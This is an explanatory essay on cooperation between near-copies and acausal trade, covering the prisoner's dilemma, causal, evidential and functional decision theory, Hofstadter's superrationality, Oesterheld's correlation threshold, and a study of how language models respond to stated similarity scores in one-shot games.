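# Cooperation between near-copies and exchange between agents with different values

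## What separates cooperating with a copy from trading with someone who wants something else?

Decision theory studies how a single agent should choose, and game theory studies choices whose results also depend on what other agents choose. Both apply to a small family of problems in which two agents cannot communicate or make binding agreements, yet both would gain if each did something for the other. In the best-known version, which philosophers have argued about since the 1970s, the agents are copies or near-copies, meaning that their decision processes match except in details that do not affect the decision at hand. In a newer and far more speculative version, the two agents want different things and have different things to offer. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) extended the argument for cooperation between similar players to civilizations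 so far apart that they can never interact.

### The game

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the problem. Two players sit in separate rooms and play once. Each can pay $1 to give the other $3. These numbers come from Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL*, an essay on deals between distant agents.

| | The other pays | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **She pays** | $2 for her, $2 for the other | −$1 for her, $3 for the other |
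| **She refuses** | $3 for her, −$1 for the other | nothing for either |

Refusing leaves her $1 better off in each column, so in game theory terms refusing dominates paying. The other player faces the same table. If both refuse for this reason, they get nothing, when they could have had $2 each by paying. By convention, paying is called "cooperating" and refusing is called "defecting". Because there is only one round, neither player can build a reputation or punish the other later, so the usual explanations of why selfish people cooperate do not apply.

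Oesterheld defines a game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. A game is symmetric if all players have the same options and swapping the players leaves the payoffs unchanged. With two players, this means the first gets the same payoff from doing *a* while the second does *b* as the second gets from doing *a* while the first does *b*. The dollar game is symmetric in this sense.

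An action is a single thing a player can do, such as paying. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to everything she might observe before acting. In the dollar game she observes nothing, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action. The difference matters in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use to distinguish the main decision theories. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival, and nobody can force her to pay once she is there. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, the act of paying only loses her $1,000, but the policy of paying on arrival is what gets her out of the desert. A conditional policy is a policy in which the action depends on a prediction of the other party's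 action or policy.

### Three theories of a correlated choice

Now suppose the other player is a copy. The main decision theories agree that an agent should maximize expected utility, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability if she acts in a given way, but they disagree about how to interpret that "if".

Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act with the best expected effects. If the other player pays with probability *q*, she can expect 3*q* − 1 dollars from paying and 3*q* from refusing. Her choice has no effect on what happens in the other room, so *q* is the same either way, and refusing is a dollar better whatever *q* is, even against an exact copy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) reports that many decision theorists accept this result, but argues that anyone who meets an opponent guaranteed to act identically would do better to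 cooperate.

CDT does recommend cooperation if the player can commit to it before she is copied. Oesterheld imagines a player who learns in the morning that she will be copied overnight and will play against the copies the next day. Because the copies will be made from her present self, binding herself to cooperate now would cause them to cooperate too, so CDT recommends it. CDT gives her no such reason to cooperate with a copy that already exists.

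Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act with the best expected outcome conditional on her performing it. The probability that the other player pays now depends on which act she is considering, because her decision is evidence about a mind that works like hers. If she pays, an exact copy pays too and she ends with $2. If she refuses, both refuse and she ends with nothing. Paying can also be the better choice when the likeness is imperfect. In Finnveden's version of the game, each player thinks that her cooperating makes the other's cooperation 50 percentage points more likely, so her expected gain from paying is half of $3, minus the $1 she pays, or 50 cents. From here on, "correlation" means this difference in the probability of the other's cooperation between the case where she cooperates and the case where she defects, provided that it arises because the two reason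 alike.

Critics usually object that EDT does not distinguish useful evidence from useless evidence. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Refraining would be evidence of not having the lesion, so the standard form of EDT recommends it, although it protects nobody. Some defenders reply that the agent can already feel the urge to smoke, and that once she has taken the urge into account, her act gives her no further evidence about the lesion. The same reply could threaten the case for cooperating with a copy, if a player could detect her own inclination before deciding. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) recounts the philosopher Ahmed's answer for the prisoner's dilemma, that before she decides, a player has to treat either decision as a sign of her partner's, because either would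 show where their common reasoning leads. That seems right for copies who are still thinking, but less obviously right for players who start with a strong leaning and know it.

With functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares aim to justify cooperating with a copy without also advising against smoking in the lesion case. An agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results everywhere that function is computed. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. The agent and her copy are related in the same way, so when she imagines the function returning "pay", she imagines both players paying. The lesion doesn't compute the function, so she imagines it unchanged whether or not she smokes. FDT therefore recommends cooperating with the copy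 and smoking.

FDT asks what would follow if a function that returns "pay" on a given input returned "refuse" instead, which is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists and call this the main drawback of their theory relative to CDT. FDT cooperates with a twin because it chooses policies instead of actions and also takes into account the logical link between the two agents' policies. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that in a purely physical causal model, the agent's policy has no effect on the twin's. An agent who picks the best policy but considers only physical causes therefore still defects.

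The dispute over copies is a version of an older one about Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to also take a second box, which visibly holds $1,000. In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis argued that each player in a prisoner's dilemma faces a Newcomb problem. In the dollar game, the closed box holds $3 or nothing, depending on what the other player does, and the visible box holds the $1 that a player keeps by refusing to pay. Paying is equivalent to taking only the closed box. *When to take one box, when to take two* also records an objection by Bermúdez, who holds that a player in a strategic game by definition does not know the other's choice, whereas Newcomb's problem ties prediction to action. The objection may be fair for games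 between arbitrary strangers, but it has less force when the setup specifies that the other player is a copy, since that fact ties the two choices together.

Professional philosophers have not settled the matter. In a survey published in 2014, which Oesterheld cites, about 30% favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both. An experiment could not settle it either, because the disagreement is about what would have happened if the player had chosen differently. If she cooperates with her copy and collects $2, the causal theorist replies that the copy would have paid anyway and that she could have had $3.

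### What the players care about

This would not be a dilemma if the copies wanted the same outcome. Whether they do depends on what kind of values they have, even though copies have the "same" values in the everyday sense.

Values are self-centred if they concern one's own payoff. Two exact copies can both want "more money for me" and still be opposed, because "me" refers to a different copy in each case. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) reprints a letter he sent to twenty friends inviting them to play a prisoner's dilemma for real money. He tells them that each player should want only as much money as possible for himself or herself. Players should not try to beat the others, count on sharing the winnings later, or try to maximize the total that the magazine pays out.

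Shared values are preferences about the state of the world that are the same whoever holds them. If the two copies share the aim of maximizing the pair's total, paying takes $1 from that total and adds $3, a net gain of $2 whatever the other copy does. Both therefore pay under CDT, EDT and FDT alike, and neither needs to reason about correlation. For a player who cares partly about the other's money, the conflict disappears once she values a dollar for the other at more than a third of a dollar for herself, because the $3 she gives is then worth more to her than the $1 she spends.

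Copies with shared values have nothing to trade, but they may still need to coordinate. Suppose two copies want a theorem proved and don't care about having a second proof. If they reason identically, they may both set to work on it and waste half the effort. They need to divide the labour, but neither has to give anything up for the other.

The textbook story of two prisoners is a poor test of people's intuitions because real people rarely have purely selfish values. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky (2008) complained that readers told to imagine being selfish still care about the other prisoner. He replaced the prisoners with humanity and a paperclip maximizer, an agent that values only the number of paperclips in its own universe. Both can use a substance that will either save human lives or make paperclips. If both cooperate, humanity saves two billion lives and the maximizer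 gains two paperclips. If both defect, humanity saves one billion lives and the maximizer gains one paperclip. If only one side defects, it gets three billion lives or three paperclips, and the other side gets nothing. Few readers will want to be fair to the maximizer, but both sides still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Yudkowsky's example also shows that a difference in values does not by itself break the symmetry. If we measure each side's result in the units it cares about, humanity and the paperclip maximizer face the same payoff table. The selfish copies also want different things, since each wants money in its own account. Oesterheld relies on this parallel when he moves from players with separate bank balances to distant agents with separate moral aims. If trading with a stranger differs in kind from cooperating with a copy, the difference must lie elsewhere, perhaps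 in what each party can do for the other or in how much their reasoning has in common.

### Two examples

The first running example is the dollar game between two copies. Their values are self-centred, they have the same two options, and each knows the other is a copy.

The second comes from Finnveden. Alice wants paperclips to exist and Bob wants staples to exist. They live in different parts of the universe and will never exchange a message or an object. Alice can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Bob can make either for $6.

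| What $6 buys | Paperclips | Staples |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice** (wants paperclips) | 1 | 6 |
| **Bob** (wants staples) | 1 | 1 |

Neither of them cares where the goods are or who made them. This matters because a paperclip maximizer like Yudkowsky's, which cares only about paperclips in its own universe, could gain nothing from a distant partner's factory. Trade also reverses the position of the copies in the first example, because an exact copy of Alice would want paperclips too and would have no deal to offer her. She can trade only with someone whose aims differ from hers, which makes that partner less like her.

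The game between Alice and Bob is not symmetric. Alice can create six staples by giving up one paperclip, while Bob can create only one paperclip by giving up one staple, so swapping their positions would change the payoffs. They also have no single cooperative action in common. Alice can spend any share of her money on staples and Bob any share of his on paperclips, so each would have to work out how much help from one corresponds to how much from the other. Whether a deal is possible at all depends on how strongly their decisions correlate.

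### The question

Hofstadter introduced the word "superrational" in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column to describe reasoners who take into account that the others reason as they do. "Acausal trade" is a later term for an exchange without any contact, in which each side benefits the other because of what it infers about the other's policy. An article on acausal trade, on the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong since 2012, traces the idea from Hofstadter through the work of Gary Drescher.

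The LessWrong article presents acausal trade as a step beyond the ideas it grew out of, since the agents need not be identical, or similar, or have the same utility function. Oesterheld allows that superrationality may be a special case of acausal trade, but notes that people usually have a different mechanism in mind, in which each agent needs a model of the other, whereas copies can rely on being alike. Alice and Bob face different choices about paperclips and staples, but they may face the same choice about whether to follow a common procedure for finding fair deals. If they reason alike about that choice, they are in nearly the same position as copies. The case for exchange between agents with different values and options may then be the argument for cooperation between copies applied one level up, rather than a real generalization of it.

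## Why would two identical reasoners cooperate?

If the argument for trade between Alice and Bob is the copies' argument applied one level up, it has the same weaknesses. For two copies in the dollar game, the copies' argument has five steps.

1. The players reason alike.
2. They face the same situation, and each knows that the other is a copy.
3. They will therefore make the same choice, so the two outcomes in which one pays and the other refuses cannot occur.
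4. Of the two outcomes that remain, each player prefers the one where both pay, because it gives her $2 instead of nothing.
5. Each player should therefore pay.

Most of the controversy is about the last step. Someone can accept that the copies' choices will match and still deny that a player should decide as if she were choosing between the two matching outcomes.

### Hofstadter's letter

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Hofstadter's 1983 column about his letter to twenty friends. Each friend was to send him a C for "cooperate" or a D for "defect", which he would match against each of the other nineteen replies. A pair of Cs earned each player $3, and a pair of Ds earned each $1. When a D met a C, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would get $57 if everyone sent C and $19 if everyone sent D. A lone defector would get $95.

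Hofstadter expected the players to make the same choice because he thinks reasoning is objective in the way arithmetic is. If a valid argument settles what to do, every rational player in the same situation will find it, so either all of them will send C or all of them will send D. A player who sees this only has to compare those two outcomes, and she gets more if everyone sends C ($57) than if everyone sends D ($19).

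Hofstadter compares deciding whether to cooperate to working out a sum. He blames the word "choose" for making his argument sound to many people like a belief that one player's decision magically reaches the others. Schoolchildren don't choose what 507 divided by 13 is, and a girl in one county and a boy in another will both get 39. Before she starts, the girl can reason that if the answer turns out to be 49, the boy will write 49 too. Suppose other people's answers are already in sealed envelopes on her desk. If she corrects her 49 to 39, she changes her mind about what the envelopes contain without changing their contents. Hofstadter thinks the same is true of Cs and Ds, so he recommends cooperating even when the other players' letters are already on the table.

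The comparison answers the charge of magic, but the girl cannot make the answer 49 by preferring it. Hofstadter's player does send C because she prefers a world where everyone sends C to one where everyone sends D. The cases are alike only if comparing those worlds is the rational method for choosing a letter, as long division is for the sum. A causal theorist thinks the rational method is to check which letter earns more against any fixed set of replies. Rational players who all used that method would be just as unanimous in sending D. Hofstadter grants that a player convinced of either letter should expect the others to send it too, so unanimity alone doesn't favour C.

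Fourteen of the friends defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. One defector, Scott Buresh, came close to Hofstadter's argument. He assumed that everybody thought the way he did, and since he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, he concluded that about a third of the others would cooperate. He then calculated that he would earn about three times as much by defecting. But he didn't account for the others making this last calculation too, as they would if he was typical. Hofstadter's general reply to players who hope to exploit their fellow reasoners is that "choosing D undermines your reasons for doing so", because these players expect the others to cooperate only because they assume the others think as they do.

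The result is weak evidence against the argument, because the friends were not copies. Hofstadter's letter also called them bright but did not stress that everyone would rely on reason alone, an omission he later regretted.

In his view, each player must be rational and must also rely on the others to be rational, on the others to rely on everyone's rationality, and so on. He calls such reasoners superrational. (Oesterheld explains that "super" here means inclusive, as in "superorganism", not extraordinarily intelligent.) A game that Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented illustrates how fragile this mutual reliance can be. Twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who held back get nothing. Everyone does best if all hold back, yet a player who suspects that one person might waver begins to waver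 herself, realizes that the others must be having the same thought, and ends up pushing. A player who knows that the others are her exact copies can avoid this, because they share any doubts she has and she can be sure that all of them will deal with those doubts in the same way.

### Restricting the game to equal choices

Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018) formalize the argument in *Superrational types*. For two players in a symmetric game, write u(x, y) for a player's payoff when she does x and the other does y. Tohmé and Viglizzo consider only the outcomes in which both players do the same thing, which lie on the diagonal of the payoff table, and look for the best of these. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory, no player can gain by changing only her own choice. When both players choose the same action c, Tohmé and Viglizzo's condition is therefore u(c, c) ≥ u(x,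 x) for every action x, while Nash equilibrium requires u(c, c) ≥ u(x, c).

| | Condition, for every alternative a | In the dollar game |
|---|---|---|
| **Superrational** | u(c, c) ≥ u(a, a) | Both pay, since 2 ≥ 0 |
| **Nash equilibrium** | u(c, c) ≥ u(a, c) | Both refuse, since 0 ≥ −1 |

In the superrational condition, both players switch to the alternative together, while in the Nash condition only one switches. Mutual payment fails the Nash condition because a player who switches alone raises her payoff from $2 to $3. Fourny (2017) describes the Nash approach as treating an agent's choice as independent of the past. That approach includes taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, while taking only the closed box belongs to a "non-Nashian" approach.

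Symmetry guarantees that the superrational condition has a solution when the list of actions is finite. In a symmetric game, players who all choose the same action get the same payoff, so at least one action must be best for every player if everyone chooses it. Tohmé and Viglizzo show how this can fail without symmetry. In their example, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other prefers ballet, so no single action would be best for both if both chose it.

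The players might also do better by rolling dice. Hofstadter checks this by supposing that each of two players cooperates with the same probability p, using separate dice. With his payoffs, a player expects

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p².

The terms on the left cover mutual cooperation, her defecting against a cooperator, and mutual defection. The total increases with p, from $1 at p = 0 to $3 at p = 1, so certain cooperation is best. In the dollar game, the same calculation gives 2p dollars, which is also highest when both players are certain to pay.

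None of this mathematics gives a player a reason to ignore the outcomes off the diagonal. Tohmé and Viglizzo acknowledge that the definition doesn't explain why anyone would play this way, and they then model players whose beliefs limit the choices they can conceive of. Before Hofstadter wrote, philosophers were already arguing about whether such beliefs are justified.

### Davis, Lewis and the twins

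Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the symmetry argument to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who put it forward in 1966 without pressing it very hard. Binmore, in a review of *The Complexity of Cooperation*, also credits Rapoport but calls the argument the "Symmetry Fallacy". The philosopher Lawrence Davis took it up in 1977 and 1985. According to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Davis tried to show that under certain conditions rationality prescribes cooperation in a game played only once.

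Davis's players are alike because both are rational. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, remarks that they could equally be alike because they are prone to the same sorts of irrationality. He also cites an earlier prisoner's dilemma between twins, from Robert Nozick's 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem, as a case where one player is an extremely reliable replica of the other. We might therefore expect players to choose alike because they are all rational or because they think in similar ways. Oesterheld separates these two grounds with two versions of a game for twenty people, in which each can either give every other player $2 or take $5 for herself. In one version, the players learn from a letter that they are all rational. In the other, they learn that they think in similar ways about strange decision problems. The payoffs are the same in both versions, $38 each if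 everyone gives and $5 each if everyone takes, but an objection to one version may not apply to the other.

Lewis arrived at his equivalence by removing what he considered inessential from Newcomb's problem. In his prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner can take $1,000, and each gets a million dollars if and only if the other leaves the thousand alone. Lewis argues that the prediction in Newcomb's problem doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process that could serve as the basis for one. One such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the agent in a replica of her predicament and seeing what it does. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, which the fellow prisoner is. She doesn't have to be a good replica, because with these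 sums the conflict arises even if her choice matches the agent's only slightly more often than chance.

Lewis did not see this as a reason to cooperate, though it can look like one. He takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and he would defect no matter how alike the partners were or how certain they were of making the same choice.

### Does dominance still apply between copies?

Lewis argues from dominance that the agent should defect, because she is a thousand dollars better off if she takes her thousand, whatever her partner does. Howard lists two other arguments for defecting, that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and that defecting has the best worst-case outcome. He considers dominance the most powerful of the three.

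Defenders of symmetry reply that dominance compares outcomes that cannot both occur. A player in the dollar game would get $3 only if she refused while her copy paid, and copies don't choose differently. Leslie (1991) illustrates this with a double in the other half of a divided universe. If Leslie wants a bird killed over there, he need only throw a stone at the corresponding bird on his own side, because his double must throw one too. He calls this "quasi-causing" the other bird's death. He concedes that it isn't true causation but says it guarantees results just as well. He thinks Lewis should have been persuaded by his own points.

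Lewis had already accepted most of the facts in this reply. He agrees that people who leave the thousand will probably have like-thinking partners who do the same, and that they are justified in believing so, but he denies that this belief bears on what to do. In his view, the fact that the copy *will* refuse if the player refuses doesn't settle what the copy *would have done* if a player who in fact paid had refused. Leslie's term doesn't answer this objection, because it names the guaranteed connection without showing that a rational agent should treat it as she treats a cause. But Lewis's view has a drawback too, since he has to hold that the rational choice against an exact copy is the one that reliably leaves both players with nothing.

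### Binmore's objection

Under the heading "Fallacy of the twins" in *Game Theory*, the game theorist Ken Binmore (2007) objects to the assumption that Bob will do the same as Alice whatever she chooses. Bob is supposed to be rational, and one of his two options is irrational, so he will not follow her if she picks that one. Alice can predict that they will both do whatever is rational, but she cannot choose between the two matching outcomes. Binmore finds the same mistake in the idea that a voter decides for everyone who thinks as she does. She may have 10,000 soulmates, but their decisions won't change if she stays at home. In *Why all the fuss*, Binmore (2015) recalls silently answering "I am not everybody; I am just me" when his mother asked him as a child what would happen if everybody behaved like that.

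This objection is strong when the players match only because both are rational. It exposes the gap in Hofstadter's comparison with long division, since shared rationality ensures that everyone reaches the right answer but doesn't make cooperation the right answer. The objection is much weaker when the players are copies. A copy of Alice matches her because it runs the same decision process, so if she makes a mistake, the copy makes it too. She can therefore know that they will agree before she has worked out which option is rational.

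Binmore also argues that players in a prisoner's dilemma choose independently by definition, so players whose choices are correlated are playing some other game. He accepts the symmetry argument when genes fix the behaviour of identical twins and the question is which behaviour best promotes fitness, but he says that game has only one player. Howard replies to a similar objection about computer programs that two programs could differ in everything except the subroutine they use for this game, so they would make the same choice and still be separate individuals. The copies in the dollar game also have separate bank accounts, and each would like to be the only one who refuses. Even if Binmore's definition means that they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, they still have to decide whether to pay. He would tell them to refuse, because he thinks no correlation can make a dominated option the best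 one.

Howard also designed a program, MIRROR, that seems to vindicate cooperation. It reads its opponent's code, cooperates if the code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Howard imagines a tournament between five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, with 2 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. Every program plays the nine others once. The defectors score 9 points each and the MIRRORs 13. But this is a weaker result than Hofstadter's claim about the sealed envelopes, because anyone who rewrote MIRROR to defect would change its code, and the other MIRRORs would stop cooperating with it. A causal decision theorist could therefore submit MIRROR for its effects alone. Binmore similarly argues that it may be rational for people who can visibly commit themselves in advance to choose a cooperative disposition, but that choosing a disposition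 is a different game from choosing an act. Hofstadter's players have no code to show each other, so their case for cooperating has to rest on the similarity itself.

### How little the players need to know

Players who accept the argument need to do very little to cooperate. A player in the dollar game doesn't have to investigate what her copy values, because the copy's payoffs are her own with the positions swapped. She also doesn't need a separate prediction of what the copy will do, because she will have one as soon as she reaches her own decision. The players don't have to negotiate a division either, because they get the same amount whenever they do the same thing, and so they rank the matching outcomes in the same order.

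Alice has none of these shortcuts with Bob. She must find out that he wants staples, judge whether he is likely to make paperclips for her, and settle how many staples his help is worth. Cooperation between copies is what mathematicians call a degenerate case, in which things that are normally distinct coincide. With a copy of herself, Alice would solve all three problems by asking which action would be best for her if both players took it.

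## How similar do the players have to be?

Exact copies hardly ever meet, so the argument for cooperating is of little use unless it also applies to players who differ somewhat. Oesterheld describes near-copies of a player, one of whom has forgotten a childhood memory while another is better at basketball. One may have received the rules in Times New Roman and another in Arial. These players should still almost always make the same choice. But as differences that affect their reasoning about the decision accumulate, a player's own choice becomes weaker evidence of what the others will do, and eventually she does better by refusing to cooperate.

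### The threshold

Oesterheld works out where that point lies for a player who follows EDT. Each of two players can either give the other a reward *B* or keep a smaller reward *c* for herself. Write P(C|C) for the probability that the other player cooperates given that she does, and P(C|D) for the probability that the other cooperates given that she defects. If she cooperates, she expects P(C|C) × B. If she defects, she keeps *c* for certain and expects P(C|D) × B on top of it. Cooperating is therefore better when

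P(C|C) × B > P(C|D) × B + c,

which rearranges to

B > c / (P(C|C) − P(C|D)).

The players should cooperate when the reward is larger than the cost of giving divided by the correlation between them. For exact copies the correlation is 1, so the reward only has to be larger than the cost. In Oesterheld's example, the other player is 80% likely to make the same choice, so the correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the reward has to be more than 5/3 of the cost.

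In the dollar game the cost is $1 and the reward is $3, so the correlation has to exceed 1/3. If the other player is equally likely to match either choice, a correlation of 1/3 means he matches her two times out of three, which is far less often than a copy would.

The rate at which two players agree can be a poor guide to their correlation. Suppose two strangers with nothing in common each refuse 95% of the time. They will make the same choice about 90% of the time, but neither choice is evidence about the other, so the correlation is zero. Conversely, Oesterheld notes that if two similar agents both made the same choice every time, their record would show no correlation, because neither ever varied. The correlation in the formula describes what a player should believe before she decides.

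The players also have to care about the same reasons. According to Oesterheld, if someone does something only for a particular reason, that is no evidence about what people who don't care about that reason will do. A player who cooperates because the superrational argument convinces her learns nothing from her choice about whether nineteen opponents who make fun of superrationality will cooperate, however much they resemble her in other ways.

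More players can make the threshold much lower. In Oesterheld's twenty-player game, a player gives up $5 by cooperating but can receive $2 from each of the nineteen others. If her cooperating makes each of the others more likely to cooperate, and equally so, a correlation above 5/38, or about 13%, is enough to make cooperating worthwhile.

### The devious postal worker

The probabilities in the formula depend on everything the player knows, so new information can move two people from above the threshold to below it without making them any less alike.

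Oesterheld shows this with a story about the twenty-person game. A player writes C, for "cooperate", on a postcard and takes it to the post office. The postal worker tells her that he and his colleagues have bet on the replies for years and have become almost perfect at predicting them, so they now tell every player what the others will choose. They are highly confident that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect. He hands back her postcard with a pen so that she can change her answer.

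She now has far better evidence about the others than her own choice could give her. Whether she sends C or D, she should expect about one other person to cooperate. Her choice is almost uncorrelated with theirs, so she can expect $5 more from defecting. The other players heard similar forecasts and reasoned in the same way, which is why the forecasts are accurate. She would also do best to defect if she knew that all the others were cooperating. Oesterheld's slogan for this is "lack of knowledge is evidential power". Any one player would benefit from being the only one with a forecast, but when everyone has one, nearly everyone defects and they lose most of the $38 each that they could have had.

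He thinks she could avoid this by committing to cooperate before she reached the counter, whatever the postal worker might tell her. She would then have reason to expect similar players to commit too, so a forecast of defection could no longer be self-fulfilling. An updateless agent gets the same result without actually committing, because she chooses the policy that looked best before she learned her position and keeps to it. This works if the others are updateless as well. But a player who hears that eighteen people will defect has also learned that most of the others are not following her policy, which is a reason to doubt that they were much like her.

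### Similarity inside the definition of equilibrium

Oesterheld's formula is for one player who already has her two probabilities. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, build a similar quantity into the definition of an equilibrium. Suppose both players in a symmetric game follow a strategy *s*, and one of them considers switching to *s′*. She thinks the other will make the same switch with probability *b* and will otherwise stay with *s*. The strategy *s* is a *b*-similarity equilibrium if no such switch looks profitable, that is, if for every *s′*

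u(s, s) ≥ b × u(s′, s′) + (1 − b) × u(s′, s),

where u(x, y) is again a player's payoff when she does *x* and the other does *y*.

With *b* = 0, the first term on the right vanishes and the condition becomes u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, s), which is Nash equilibrium. With *b* = 1, it becomes u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, s′), so the players must use the best strategy they could share. This is Tohmé and Viglizzo's superrational condition, except that Kundu and colleagues also allow randomized strategies. Values of *b* between 0 and 1 give a compromise between the two conditions.

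Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 5, mutual defection pays each 1, a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that if one player switches her move, the other makes the same switch with probability *b*. Under mutual defection, a player who switches to cooperating expects 5*b*, which is better than her current 1 if *b* is more than 1/5. Under mutual cooperation, a player who switches to defecting expects 6(1 − *b*) + *b*, or 6 − 5*b*, which is better than her current 5 if *b* is less than 1/5. The threshold is therefore 1/5. The only equilibrium is mutual cooperation when *b* is above it and mutual defection when *b* is below it.

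This is Oesterheld's threshold again, because cooperating in this game lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 5. The two approaches agree because a player who cooperates instead of defecting makes the other's cooperation more likely by exactly *b*. The threshold is again 1/3 for the dollar game, and it is 1/2 for the more usual payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1 (for mutual cooperation, lone cooperation, lone defection and mutual defection).

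Kundu and colleagues also prove a bound for symmetric games. Let *R* be the difference between a player's highest and lowest payoffs. In a two-player *b*-similarity equilibrium, each player gets at least what the best common strategy would give her, minus R × (1 − b). In the dollar game *R* is $4, so at *b* = 0.9 neither player can fall more than 40 cents short of $2. They actually don't fall short at all, since 0.9 is well above the threshold. With *n* players who are all equally similar, 1 − b becomes 1 − bⁿ⁻¹, so the guarantee is much weaker for a large group. With twenty players at *b* = 0.99, each could still fall short of the best common strategy's payoff by about 17% of *R*.

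There may also be no equilibrium for the bound to apply to. Kundu and colleagues describe a game like rock-paper-scissors that has no stable strategy for any *b* strictly between 0 and 1. A win is worth 2, a loss −2 and a match 1. If both players choose the same action, each wants to switch to the action that beats it, because she gets 2 if the other doesn't switch and still gets 1 if the other does the same. If both choose at random with equal probabilities, each wants to switch to a single action, because the other might make the same switch and they would then match for certain.

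Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that none of this would persuade a causal decision theorist. They offer the concept mainly to describe how some agents actually decide, and they tested it on large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots.

### What language models do with a similarity score

They gave nine models the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1 and instructed each to maximize its own points. They then told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage. They defined this as how similarly the two reason and reach conclusions when facing the same strategic problem, and said the other agent would see this information too. They varied the percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of ten and collected ten samples for each decision.

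When the prompt left out the similarity scores, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had already found that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played only once. When the prompt included the scores, the models differed widely.

| Model | Cooperation as the score rose from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0%, rising to full cooperation, which they reached between 60% and 80% |
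| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaked at 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then fell back to zero |
| GPT-4o | Randomized between the two actions at every score |

The six models in the first row seem to have weighed what they could lose by cooperating against what they could gain, because they responded to the payoffs roughly as the theory predicts. Kundu and colleagues reran the game with a smaller set of five models, raising what each player gets from the other's cooperation so that the predicted threshold fell from 1/2 to 1/5 and then to 1/10. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost all the time once the score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. Multiplying every payoff by three or ten doesn't change the predicted threshold, and it made no real difference to the models' choices. Gemini switched from defecting to cooperating more sharply when it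 had more room to reason.

With the original payoffs, the theory predicts a switch to cooperation at 50% similarity, somewhat lower than where the models reached full cooperation. This may be because a similarity percentage can mean two things. In their written reasoning, most models assumed that a partner who didn't match them would defect, which gives the predicted 50%. A few assumed that such a partner would do the opposite of what they did. In one sample at a score of 80%, Claude calculated an expected 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points from cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 from defecting. On this reading, a score of 80% is a correlation of only 0.6, as in Oesterheld's example, and cooperating gives more expected points only above 75%. Because the scores went up in tens, the first ones above the two thresholds are 60% and 80%. These are also the two ends of the range in which the six models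 reached full cooperation, though that may be a coincidence.

GPT 5.4 mini defected for a different reason. Even at 100% similarity, it reasoned that defecting was dominant, so a partner who reasoned the same way would also defect. Hofstadter's critics expect rational players to defect unanimously in this way, and Claude reasoned similarly in a sample at 100%. In the models that cooperated, superrational reasoning became more common as the similarity score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the written reasoning, while concern for the players' combined total was mostly absent. If that reasoning reflects why they acted, they cooperated out of self-interest.

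With a third player, the models cooperated less than the theory predicts. Each player could contribute one unit to a pool, which grew by half and was then split equally among all three. The predicted threshold is still 1/2, but Claude stopped cooperating, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and only Gemini cooperated at high rates at 60% similarity and above. Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50% similarity to each of two partners, both would contribute only a quarter of the time. But that shouldn't matter here, since how much a player can expect to gain by contributing depends only on the expected number of other contributors.

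The most worrying result is that some models cooperated more when given high similarity scores that carried no information. In some runs, models were told that the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had assigned to each agent. Such a score is no evidence of how the partner will decide, but a high one still raised cooperation in Gemini and Claude. DeepSeek and Gemma largely discounted the score, but at 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. So a model may follow the right formula and still cooperate for no good reason, because it doesn't check whether the score is informative.

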